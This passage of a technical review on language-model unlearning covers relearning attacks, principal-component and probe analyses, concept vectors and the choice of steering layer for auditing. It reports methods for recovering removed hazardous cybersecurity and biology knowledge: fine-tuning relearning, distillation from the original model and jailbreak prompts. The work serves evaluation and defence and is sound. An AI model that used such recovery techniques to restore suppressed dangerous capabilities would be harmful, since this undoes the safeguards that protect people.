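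They then retrained models on the full grammar to see how quickly the deleted rules came back. Before the representations deteriorated, the models relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model could learn them. Most of this advantage later disappeared. But relearning began to slow while the probe was still almost perfect, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely and retraining had to undo that. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that information is gone from the hidden states. These relearning results come from a single random seed.

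The same pattern appeared in a 34-million-parameter model trained on mixed English and French text. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped producing French well before step 100. The difference between its hidden states for coherent and scrambled French sentences began to shrink only after about 100 steps. Before that point, the model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained. When retrained much later, it needed nearly as much training as a model trained only on English.

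The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5B and 1.5B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on code in a single formatting style and found a similar separation only in some cases. They suggest that unlearned language models are often in the intermediate period, when behaviour has changed but representations are largely intact. This is plausible for short unlearning runs, and it also fits a result from Tang and Khanna. They trained QwQ for 2,366 steps instead of 500 and found that ten steps of deceptive examples still restored most of the behaviour.

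But unlearning methods may not follow the same timescales. RMU and PARS act on the hidden states directly, so they don't depend on random drift. Drift is also a poor way to erase one subject, because it can erode anything the model no longer needs for its training data. The bilingual model lost its French because nothing in the English text required it. A developer who relied on very long training to remove dangerous biology could lose other abilities the retain set doesn't cover.

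## Which directions unlearning moves, and attempts to remove them

Probes and decoders can often detect a subject in a model that no longer generates text about it. Several researchers have therefore examined which individual directions unlearning moves, which ones fine-tuning moves back, and whether training or editing can remove a chosen direction.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a collection of hidden states, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. In language models, a few dominant components account for most of the variance, and thousands of minor components share the rest.

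A principal component may not be a concept direction. PCA uses no labels, so the first component of a set of cybersecurity texts might separate code from English prose. Whatever all the texts have in common ends up in the average that PCA subtracts.

### What moves and what comes back

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured movement along each component while Llama-3.1-8B unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and then relearned it. They used each layer's MLP output before the layer adds it to the residual stream, so their results describe that output, not the residual stream itself.

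Write h_o for a state in the original model, h_u for the same state after unlearning, h_r for the state after relearning, and v_k for component k. The two measures are

change ratio = |(h_u − h_o)·v_k| / Σ_j |(h_u − h_o)·v_j|

recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r)·v_k / (h_u − h_o)·v_k

The change ratio is a component's share of the total movement. The recovery ratio is the fraction of that component's movement that relearning reverses. An invented state with three components shows how they work:

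| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| After unlearning | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After relearning | 9.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Change ratio | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Recovery ratio | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Gradient ascent mostly moved the model's states along the first few components. Relearning often reversed over 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor components. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern with NPO, RMU and a third method, and also when they trained small adapters instead of all the weights.

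The example also shows why the change ratio can mislead. Unlearning halves all three components, but the first accounts for 77% of the change because it was largest to begin with. The paper's theory similarly predicts that movement along each component is roughly proportional to its standard deviation σ_k. If so, a feature on a minor component could move less in absolute terms than one on a dominant component, but by about the same fraction of its usual spread.

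The recovery ratio is more informative, although it becomes unstable where unlearning barely moved a component. The theory gives

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If a dominant component's standard deviation is ten times that of a minor one, its σ² is a hundred times as large. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the movement along the dominant component, it has reversed only about 3% along the minor one. The derivation treats the model as approximately linear and assumes that the relearning texts vary along the same components as the forget set.

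### Unlearning along minor components

If changes along minor components last longer, a developer could try to confine unlearning to them. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the forget set's average direction and top components from the states before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss depends only on what remains.

Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes each MLP output toward being orthogonal to its original value. In some runs they also used Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

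To test recovery, they divided the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible. They unlearned both parts, fine-tuned the model on the larger one (80%), and measured accuracy on the other. The fine-tuning data should not supply the missing answers, which guards against the problem with decoders trained on related questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing would give 25%.

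| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
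| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |

MCU alone barely increased resistance to relearning. CIR produced most of the resistance, and adding MCU increased it further. On cybersecurity, CIR worked better with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights where small changes have little effect, than with MCU. CIR and MCU together hardly affected general knowledge. In the cybersecurity experiment, the MMLU score was 64.7%, compared with 65.1% originally.

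These differences are measured on few questions. The full sets contain 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, so the held-out parts have only about 41 and 29. One biology question is worth more than 3 points, about the size of MCU's improvement over CIR alone. The researchers also chose the number of components to subtract by looking at accuracy after relearning, which probably slightly inflates MCU's results.

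A control supports their explanation. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 36.9% when they subtracted 32 middle components and 37.6% when they subtracted 32 random directions, compared with 31.6% for MCU, which subtracts the top components.

They also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's MLP outputs. This attack raised cybersecurity accuracy to 58.6% after unlearning with gradient ascent, but only to 28.7% after unlearning with CIR and MCU. Against MCU, it recovered less of the cybersecurity material than ordinary relearning did, although they call it strictly stronger.

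A model that resists relearning after MCU may still have the concept direction. The average direction that MCU excludes from its loss contains whatever the forget-set texts share, which probably includes much of their general subject. A probe for whether a text is about cybersecurity might therefore work as well as before, even if individual facts are much harder to recover.

### PCA drift, CKA and four regimes of forgetting

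Xu and colleagues used principal components to measure how much unlearning changes a model overall. PCA similarity is the cosine between a layer's first component before and after unlearning. PCA shift measures how far the centre of the hidden states moves in the plane of the original model's first two components. The mean PCA distance is the average size of this shift over all layers.

They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs before and after unlearning. CKA is 1 when the two patterns are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

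CKA and PCA similarity can give different results. In the two-number model from the first section, the concept moved from the first number to the second. The first principal component rotated 90 degrees, so PCA similarity fell to 0. But CKA stayed at 1 because every pair of texts was as similar as before. Someone who checked only CKA might conclude that unlearning had changed nothing, even though the old steering vector would no longer match the concept.

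After a single unlearning request on Yi-6B, both measures stayed close to 1. This is compatible with the movement Xiao and colleagues found, because hidden states can move along a component without the component changing direction.

Xu and colleagues then classified forgetting by whether general ability survived and whether brief fine-tuning brought the forgotten material back:

| | Relearning restores the forget set | Relearning fails |
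|---|---|---|
| Retain-set accuracy holds | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |
| Retain-set accuracy collapses | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

A developer wants irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, which did not occur in their main experiments. They saw the other three regimes often. Gradient ascent over 100 successive requests produced both kinds of catastrophic forgetting, depending on the learning rate:

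| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Mean PCA distance, unlearned | Mean PCA distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy was very low in all three unlearned models, but the PCA distance was more than ten times larger in the one that did not recover. The distance could therefore predict recovery without an attack, as Peleg and colleagues hoped fragmentation would. In these runs, though, it mainly separated a badly damaged model from a completely broken one. The broken model's retain-set accuracy also stayed near 2% after relearning, so its failure to recover the forget set is not evidence that unlearning removed one subject selectively.

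### A case that seemed irreversible

Xu and colleagues looked for irreversible forgetting without general damage by combining gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, which updates only the weights it identifies as influential. They also restricted the relearning data to half of the retain set in one run and to unrelated text in another.

| | Retain-set relearning | Unrelated-text relearning |
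|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy after unlearning | 37.8% | 27.8% |
| Forget accuracy after relearning | 46.9% | 31.5% |
| Retain accuracy after unlearning | 55.9% | 51.4% |
| Mean PCA distance on the forget set after unlearning | 11.8 | 26.0 |

Forget-set accuracy had been 78.9%, so relearning recovered only a small part of the loss. However, the fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten material, and in the main experiments as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The result therefore shows resistance only to an attacker who has none of the original material, which is weaker than erasure.

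There was also some general damage, with accuracy on the retain set falling from 65.5% by about 10 points in one run and 14 in the other. The researchers call the forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible and say they can't give precise thresholds for the regimes.

The first run also shows a limit of PCA distance as a predictor of recovery. Its distance was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 of a gradient-ascent model that recovered completely. The two runs used different unlearning methods and relearning data. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that PCA distance predicts recovery when the relearning budget and data source stay fixed.

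### Training against the probe's direction

Rupa and Andy tried to remove the direction that a probe uses to distinguish memorised text from paraphrases. They first checked whether four existing methods affected it in Pythia-70M: gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and training on "I don't know" answers. Recall suppression in the table is the fall in the memorised text's log-probability per token, in nats. The capability score is the original model's perplexity on other text divided by the edited model's.

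| Method | Recall suppression | Capability kept | Probe accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 100% | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9% | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 38.9% | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0% | 0.857 |
| "I don't know" answers | 1.05 | 79.4% | 0.929 |
| Probe-geometry alignment | 3.25 | 88.6% | 1.000 |

The four methods left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged, but NPO and the "I don't know" training are better tests than the other two because they clearly reduced recall while leaving much of the model usable. RMU hardly reduced recall, and gradient ascent left the model unusable. The sample is also tiny. The accuracies match 12, 13 and 14 correct out of 14, which is consistent with seven memorised passages and their seven paraphrases.

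Stronger evidence comes from a very small transformer that had memorised nine strings. Rupa and Andy trained it to imitate a second model with the same architecture that had never memorised them. After this training, the first model no longer recited the strings, and its perplexity on other text was almost identical to the second model's. But a probe still reached 0.922 on the first model, compared with at most 0.661 on the second. Most unlearning studies lack this baseline, and the gap between the two scores is evidently due to some of the memorisation surviving in the first model.

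Their own method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), trains the model to reduce the difference along the probe's direction:

L = L_text + λ E[(w·(h_mem − h_par))²]

w is the probe's direction at one layer, scaled to length 1, and h_mem and h_par are the hidden states for a memorised passage and its paraphrase. The average runs over passages and layers. L_text is the ordinary training loss on other text, included to protect general ability. In Pythia-70M, they refit the probe every 25 steps because its direction changes during training.

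PGA constrains one number per layer and leaves the other directions free. Penalising the whole difference between the hidden states also suppressed recall, but it reduced general ability much more than PGA did. PGA suppressed recall at least 6.6 times as much for each nat lost on other text.

### Why accuracy can fall below chance

After PGA, a new probe at the last layer misclassified every held-out passage. As in the two-number model, this means the signal was reversed rather than missing.

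The 1.000 in the table is Rupa and Andy's corrected score, the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. With seven passages, an uninformative probe averages about 0.656 on this score. With shuffled labels, the best of five layers reached 0.929 at least 5% of the time, so even a high corrected score is weak evidence from such a small sample.

The correction may also overstate what an attacker could learn, because testing on held-out passages can itself produce reversed answers. Suppose that three memorised passages differ from their paraphrases by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction, which sum to zero. A probe trained on the two −1 passages gets the +2 passage wrong. A probe trained on the +2 passage and one −1 passage gets the other −1 passage wrong, because its training differences average +0.5. The accuracy is 0, but these differences give no basis for predicting the sign for a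 fourth passage.

PGA could produce this pattern by reducing the difference the passages share. A useful test would be to apply the reversed probe to memorised passages that PGA didn't train on. If the probe still worked, the model would have a reversed memorisation signal that an attacker could use.

Rupa and Andy also tested eight kinds of classifier on hidden states averaged over all tokens, whereas PGA had constrained only the last token. The best classifier scored 0.979. They then trained a version of PGA on the averaged states. At layer 3, a new linear probe scored only 0.548, but the strongest nonlinear classifier still scored 0.789. Readability rose back to 0.929 at the last layer.

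The result also depended on the layer in Mistral-7B. They applied PGA at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, where corrected accuracy fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.500 and 0.714. At the most readable unconstrained layer, corrected accuracy was still 0.881. An auditor who checked only those five layers would miss much of the remaining signal.

### The vectors that write a concept

The directions considered so far come from hidden states. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, instead looked for concepts in the model's weights. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

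output = Σ_j m_j v_j

where the coefficients m_j depend on the input and the vectors v_j are columns of the weights. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, one vector's highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". Whenever its coefficient is large, the MLP adds this Harry Potter vector to the residual stream.

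The researchers call such vectors concept vectors. They searched for them in Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B, using GPT-4 to rate each vector's highest-scoring tokens and then checking the candidates by hand. They then added noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers changed substantially for that concept but not for others. This left 105 vectors in Llama and 180 in OLMo, from layers 8 to 28. These vectors and a set of questions about each concept make up the ConceptVectors benchmark.

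The table gives results for Llama from the 2024 preprint *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. Answer overlap is the BLEU score between the model's answers before and after unlearning, so 1 means no change.

| Method | Cosine of old and new vector | Overlap of top tokens | Answer overlap, unlearned concept | Answer overlap, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
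| DPO | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Direct ablation | 0.179 | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

The fine-tuning methods changed the answers a lot but barely altered the vectors. MEMIT, which edits the MLP weights for specific facts, changed the vectors somewhat more. The version of MEMIT in the table also trains against the old answers.

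The vectors mostly survived in the weights, but the MLP wrote less of them to the residual stream. For ten concepts, Hong and colleagues found an average coefficient of 2.50 before unlearning, 2.14 after gradient ascent with a retain term, and 1.42 after DPO. The strongest jailbreak prompt, designed to get around the unlearning, raised the coefficient to 3.14 in the gradient ascent model and 2.16 in the DPO model. It also raised the original model's coefficient to 3.58, so the increase isn't specific to unlearned models.

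### What direct ablation does

Direct ablation adds random noise to the concept vector and then applies gradient ascent to that vector alone. This destroyed the vector's association with the concept's tokens and substantially changed answers about the concept. But at these settings, answers about other concepts changed almost as much, with an overlap of 0.534 compared with 0.462 for the target concept.

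The word "ablation" is also slightly misleading, because the added noise doesn't reduce the vector to zero. In Llama, the new vector was a distance of about 6.4 from the old one and had a cosine of 0.179 with it. If the noise was at right angles to the original vector, the noise was over five times as long as that vector. The MLP would then add a large random vector where it used to add the concept, much as RMU does. Some of the change in the answers could come from that disturbance rather than from the missing concept.

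Adding noise to a randomly chosen concept vector hardly affected the answers. But an unrelated vector probably has a small coefficient for these questions, so little of its noise would enter the residual stream. Setting the relevant concept's vector to zero would be a cleaner test of whether the answers depend on it.

The jailbreak results are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues tested ten concepts with four attacks: two crafted prompts, a third attack that used examples, and a fourth that used another language. They also varied the settings of each unlearning method. On Llama, at settings that kept answer overlap on other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8, ablation held the jailbroken model's overlap on the target concept to 0.05 or less. With similar overlap on other concepts, most other methods left overlap on the target at least 0.4 higher than ablation did.

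Developers may not be able to use ablation for most subjects, because they must first find a vector that represents the concept. The benchmark includes only concepts for which such a vector exists and affects the answers. Many concepts may depend on several vectors or share them with other concepts. Hong and colleagues therefore treat ablation as an upper bound on what a method could achieve on their benchmark.

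### Recovery tests

These studies provide the best evidence that unlearning can remove a direction or make a lasting change, but they tested their methods differently.

| Method | Main recovery tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIR and MCU | Fine-tuning on 80% of the forget set, and training on the original model's MLP outputs | Little recovery on held-out questions |
| Gradient ascent with WAGLE | Fine-tuning on retain-set or unrelated text | Little recovery, but the attacker had no forget-set data |
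| PGA | New probes of several kinds, including on averaged states | Lower readability in places, with a strong signal elsewhere |
| Direct ablation | Four jailbreak attacks | Little recovery in Llama at suitable settings |

CIR and MCU have the strongest evidence of lasting forgetting. Their attacker could train on closely related material, and the test questions covered facts outside the fine-tuning data. But Xiao and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and an accuracy test doesn't measure whether the concept direction survived. Researchers could use decoders like those of Reisizadeh and colleagues to check whether the facts remain readable.

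PGA has the opposite gap, because Rupa and Andy examined the direction but did not report how quickly a PGA-trained model relearns. Other edits to their small transformer gave no protection. The edited models relearned the secret within one to three steps, compared with two for an unedited model. Direct ablation changes its chosen vector, but a jailbreak is a weaker attack than fine-tuning, which can rebuild the vector or train other weights to write the same direction.

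## How the choice of steering layer changes the result

Xiang and colleagues searched over steering layers in unlearned models, but most research on the choice of steering layer uses ordinary models. None of the comparisons below involved an unlearned model, so they can't show which layer is best for recovering suppressed facts, but they show how much the result of a steering test can depend on the layer.

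### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose someone adds αv to the hidden state that enters layer ℓ of a model with L layers. Every later layer then receives a different input and may write something different to the residual stream. With Δ(j) for what layer j normally contributes and Δ′(j) for its contribution under steering, the last hidden state changes by

αv + Σ [Δ′(j) − Δ(j)], summed over j from ℓ to L

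The first term is the vector itself, and the sum is the later layers' response to it. If steering happens just before the last layer, only one layer can respond, so most of the effect comes from the vector. If it happens just before layer 10 of 32, 23 layers can respond.

This matters for unlearning because the steering vector v can contain the missing answer. If v raises the logit for "Ron", adding it at a late layer can make a model answer "Ron" even if the model retains no information about him. If v contains only the subject, or only a signal that counteracts refusal, the later layers have to supply the answer.

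A late vector may also come after the layers that retrieve the fact. An early vector avoids this problem, but its effect is harder to predict because more layers process it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how much small random pushes at each layer change the logits of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. On arithmetic prompts, the change per unit of push fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then rose to 1,469 at the last layer. Across five kinds of question, steering tended to work worse at the more sensitive layers (a correlation of −0.71). Part of this may be due to scale, since hidden states usually get longer with depth, which makes a push of fixed length a smaller share of the state.

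The layer where unlearning is applied matters too. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and subtract features associated with the forgotten authors from the hidden state at one layer, the fourth from the output. A steering vector added after that layer would bypass the subtraction, which might remove part of a vector added before it. Zehavi and colleagues don't claim that their layer is the best, and they leave a comparison of layers to future work.

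### The best layer varies between questions

Researchers usually choose one steering layer for all inputs. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how much this reduces steering's effectiveness, using 13 sets of 1,000 questions about personas and risky AI behaviours. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour.

They steered at every layer with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. For each coefficient, they recorded the log probability of the intended answer minus that of the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 1.26 means raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 3.5.

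The fixed layer for each behaviour was the one with the highest average steerability. The experiment compared it with the best layer for each question and with a layer that a small network predicted from the question's text.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 40 |
| Average distance of a question's best layer from the fixed one | 3.8 layers | 6.5 layers |
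| Gain in steerability from using each question's best layer | 55% | 86% |
| Steerability at the fixed layer | 1.259 | 1.493 |
| Steerability at the predicted layer | 1.502 | 1.675 |
| Questions with positive steerability, fixed layer | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Questions with positive steerability, predicted layer | 84.6% | 85.4% |

The gains of 55% and 86% are upper limits, because Gadgil and colleagues knew which answer they wanted and picked the best layer for each question after seeing the results. The predicted layers raised steerability by only 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, which is closer to what an auditor could achieve without knowing the answers.

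Even so, steering at the fixed layer failed to shift Llama's answers in the intended direction on about a quarter of the questions. If the best layer for recovering facts varies as much, a test at one layer will miss some facts that steering at another layer could have recovered. Persona questions may not predict this well, though, because the model only has to favour one of two supplied answers.

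### The logit lens and the Linear Accessibility Profile

A layer search takes many runs, so Billa looked for a way to predict the right layer without steering. The method builds on the logit lens, which treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. One applies the model's final normalisation and its output matrix W to the state, then checks which token gets the highest score. Billa's main measure is the share of prompts for which that token is the correct answer:

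A(ℓ) = share of prompts whose correct token has the highest score in W · norm(h_ℓ)

This is the first part of what Billa calls the Linear Accessibility Profile. The second part measures how much accuracy rises when a small nonlinear network, trained for this purpose, corrects the hidden state before the output matrix is applied. The third is the sensitivity to random pushes described above.

Billa uses the profile to distinguish three regimes:

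- If even the trained network can't produce the answer, the concept is not yet in the hidden state, and no steering method can work.
- If the network can produce the answer but the logit lens can't, the concept is present in a form that doesn't line up with the output matrix. Steering with a difference in means fails, though other methods might work.
- If the logit lens produces the answer, steering with a difference in means should work.

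The readout of a steered state is roughly the sum of the readouts of the original state and the vector, so if the vector's readout favours the target token, steering will too. This approximation ignores the layers between the steering layer and the readout, so it describes the vector's direct effect but not how those layers respond to it.

In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens gave no correct answers at layers 0 to 15 for any of the five kinds of question, which included arithmetic, capitals and sequences such as the days of the week. Its accuracy then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Among the layers before the last, the one with the highest accuracy was also the best or nearly the best layer for steering on all five kinds of question. For geography, the last layer had the highest accuracy overall, but steering there had only 0.1% of its best effect.

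The lens's peak accuracy also predicted which concepts would respond to steering. For 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia, its correlation with the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts where both values were near zero. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the models, but at least 0.84 in the other three.

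Lens accuracy and steering effect both rise in layers closer to the output, so depth explains part of the correlation between them. The correlation across layers was 0.78, and 0.51 after controlling for depth.

### Steering from London to Paris

Billa then tried the recommended layer in free text generation. The vector was the difference in means between 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London". Billa added it to the London prompts to see whether the completions would change.

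| | Gemma-2-2B | OLMo-2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 13 of 26 | 8 of 16 |
| Lens accuracy at the middle layer | 0 | 0 |
| Completions after steering there | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Recommended layer | 22 | 13 |
| Lens accuracy at the recommended layer | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Completion of "The capital of England is" after steering there | Begins with "Paris" | Begins with "Paris" |

Someone who steered only at the middle layer, a common default, would have concluded that the vector had no effect. The published completions all use a coefficient of 1, so a larger coefficient might have worked at that layer too.

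In the successful result, the models falsely answered that Paris is the capital of England. This doesn't show that they had stored this as a fact, because the vector came from prompts about Paris, and adding it near the output pushed the word "Paris" into the text. If the same kind of steering produces a forgotten answer, that answer may also have come from the vector rather than from the model.

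The profile may also be a misleading guide to steering an unlearned model. Suppression lowers the probability of the right answer, so the logit lens will probably miss that answer even if a trained network can detect it. This is the second regime, in which Billa expects a difference in means to fail. But Xiang and colleagues used suppression vectors, which are also averaged differences, to recover facts that the models no longer output.

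The claim that no method can work in the first regime also seems too strong. A vector that turned "England" into "France" in an early layer could make the model answer "Paris", even though the hidden state at that layer contained nothing about Paris.

### Choosing a layer by spread

Other researchers predict the steering layer from the vectors that they average to make the steering vector. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, score each layer by how widely these difference vectors spread:

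1. They rescale every coordinate of the hidden states to have the same mean and standard deviation, so that layers are comparable.
2. They subtract the hidden states within each pair of contrasting examples and treat the resulting vectors as points.
3. They connect all the points with the shortest possible set of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree, and add up the lengths. The layer with the largest total wins.

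For example, the points (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2) need lines with a total length of 2. Doubling the spread to (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, 3) raises the total to 4 but leaves the average at (3, 1). The average difference therefore affects the score only through the rescaling in the first step.

Scores based on separability work almost the other way round. They compare the distance between the two classes with the scatter inside each class. If B is the variation between classes along the steering direction, W is the variation within them, and σ scales the scatter of the examples, separability is

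B / (B + σ²W)

This score falls as the scatter σ rises, while the tree's length grows in proportion to σ. If two layers differ only in scatter, the two scores therefore rank them in opposite orders. An existing method, LayerNavigator, combines separability with the average cosine between the individual difference vectors and their mean.

TopoSteer compares layers for the same behaviour, while Braun compared different behaviours at one layer. This may explain why more scatter marks a better layer in TopoSteer, even though Braun found steering more reliable when the difference vectors agreed.

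Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on six personality traits and five models. They computed vectors from about 700 example pairs per trait and tested them on 100 held-out examples. The table shows the average probability (in percent) of the intended answer when they steered at a single layer.

| Model | No steering | Separability | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
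|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

They also steered at two and three layers at once, which makes 15 comparisons. The paper's text reports that TopoSteer won ten against LayerNavigator, tied one and lost four. Those counts match the variant in the last column, which first rescales every difference vector to length 1. The standard score won seven, tied one and lost seven.

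Nguyen and colleagues argue that other scores don't account for the varying lengths of the difference vectors, but their more successful variant discards those lengths, which weakens their explanation. Much of that variant's advantage also comes from one model, Qwen-3B. For conscientiousness in that model, steering at layers 33 to 35 gave the intended answer a probability of 84.9%, compared with 51.6% at layers 21 to 23, which LayerNavigator chose.

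The evidence against choosing layers by separability alone is clearer. This method did worse than choosing layers at random in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and worse than not steering on Qwen-3B. An auditor therefore can't assume that the layer where forget-set texts are easiest to distinguish from other texts is the right place to add a vector.

Nguyen and colleagues found that steering at candidate layers and learning which to use from the results on labelled questions worked better than TopoSteer. This method averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for TopoSteer, and took about 16 minutes instead of 8. The extra time hardly matters for an audit. Unlearning might also change a spread score by scattering the difference vectors, and nobody has yet shown that layers where this happens are good places to steer.

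### Layers that are easy to read but hard to steer

Billa also chose the steering layer by the accuracy of a logistic regression probe, which exceeded 93% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences, steering at the layer with the highest probe accuracy raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer. For arithmetic, the layer with the highest probe accuracy was nearly as good as the best one, with gains of 0.113 and 0.130.

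The target for sequences was "November", the answer to only 10 of the 433 prompts. If the probe had to separate these ten from the rest, it could score 97.7% by always guessing "not November", which is higher than the 93% it reached. The experiment therefore shows that raw probe accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the steering layer, but it doesn't show that the probe detected the concept at every layer.

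*CLaS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for steering a model to answer in a chosen language, and it covers 32 languages. Its layer-by-layer analysis found most language-specific structure in roughly layers 16 to 32, but steering also worked in earlier layers.

The benchmark also compares two kinds of vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each at its best settings. Differences in means averaged 84.5 out of 100, and directions from linear probes averaged 48.6. For Greek, the scores were 88.4 and 9.0. Training a probe finds the direction that best separates the examples, but the later layers may make little use of it.

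The result also depends on which token the hidden states are read from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors from different source texts for tasks such as mentioning coffee or using many emojis. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time with vectors read at the last token of a prompt, just before the model would produce the behaviour, and 19.8% of the time with vectors averaged over answers that already showed it. Ye and colleagues caution that being able to detect a behaviour in the hidden states does not necessarily mean being able to cause it by changing them.

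For the same reason, the depth of 0.8 that Peleg and colleagues recommend for measuring fragmentation isn't necessarily a good depth for steering.

### Strength and depth

Comparing layers at the same coefficient can also be misleading. *CLaS-Bench* reports that steering worked at low strengths in earlier layers but needed higher strengths in later ones. The benchmark rescales its vectors to length 1 before multiplying them by the coefficient. A coefficient of 5 therefore adds a vector half as long as a hidden state of length 10, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 100. The need for higher strengths in later layers fits Dang and colleagues' finding that deeper layers were less sensitive to noise.

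Setting the steering strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, as Xiang and colleagues did, puts the layers on a similar scale. The best strength can still differ between layers, because a change made at an early layer passes through more layers afterward.

The right range for the steering coefficient also depends on the model. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered models to explain things by analogy. In Gemma-2 models, text quality peaked at a coefficient of 1 and collapsed at 1.5 and above. In Qwen2.5 models, it was still rising at 2, the largest value tested. An experimenter who reused Qwen's coefficient of 2 on Gemma would see broken text and might blame the layer.

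### What a failed test rules out

A failed steering test at one layer and strength rules out very little. In Billa's experiment, the same concept in the same model looked impossible to steer at layer 13 and easy to steer at layer 22.

Steering that fails at every layer is stronger evidence that the model has lost the concept, but it still doesn't show that it has. Xu searched all the layers of seven pairs of models, each pair made up of a base model and its instruction-trained version. In the Gemma-2 base models, steering toward analogies had little effect at any layer, though it worked in the instruction-trained versions. Yet Xu could measure an analogy direction in each of these base models, and its cosine similarity to the direction in the instruction-trained version was between 0.37 and 0.66. Xu concludes that the base models contain the direction but have not learned to use it.

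This conclusion depends on what counts as having the direction. Xu computed it from prompts such as "explain using an analogy" and "explain technically", and any model whose activations reflect the wording will show some difference between them. Both versions of each model were also given the same prompts, which could account for part of the cosine. Still, an unlearned model could similarly retain a fact in its hidden states that its later layers no longer use.

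An auditor can make a failed steering test more informative by checking that the same test works on facts the model certainly has. For instance, they could choose a subject the model can still answer questions about and add a prompt instruction not to reveal the answers. The weights are unchanged, so the knowledge must still be there. If steering can't recover these answers at any layer, its failure on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If steering recovers nearly all of them, the failure is stronger evidence, although unlearning might make facts harder to recover than an instruction does.

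### False alarms from searching

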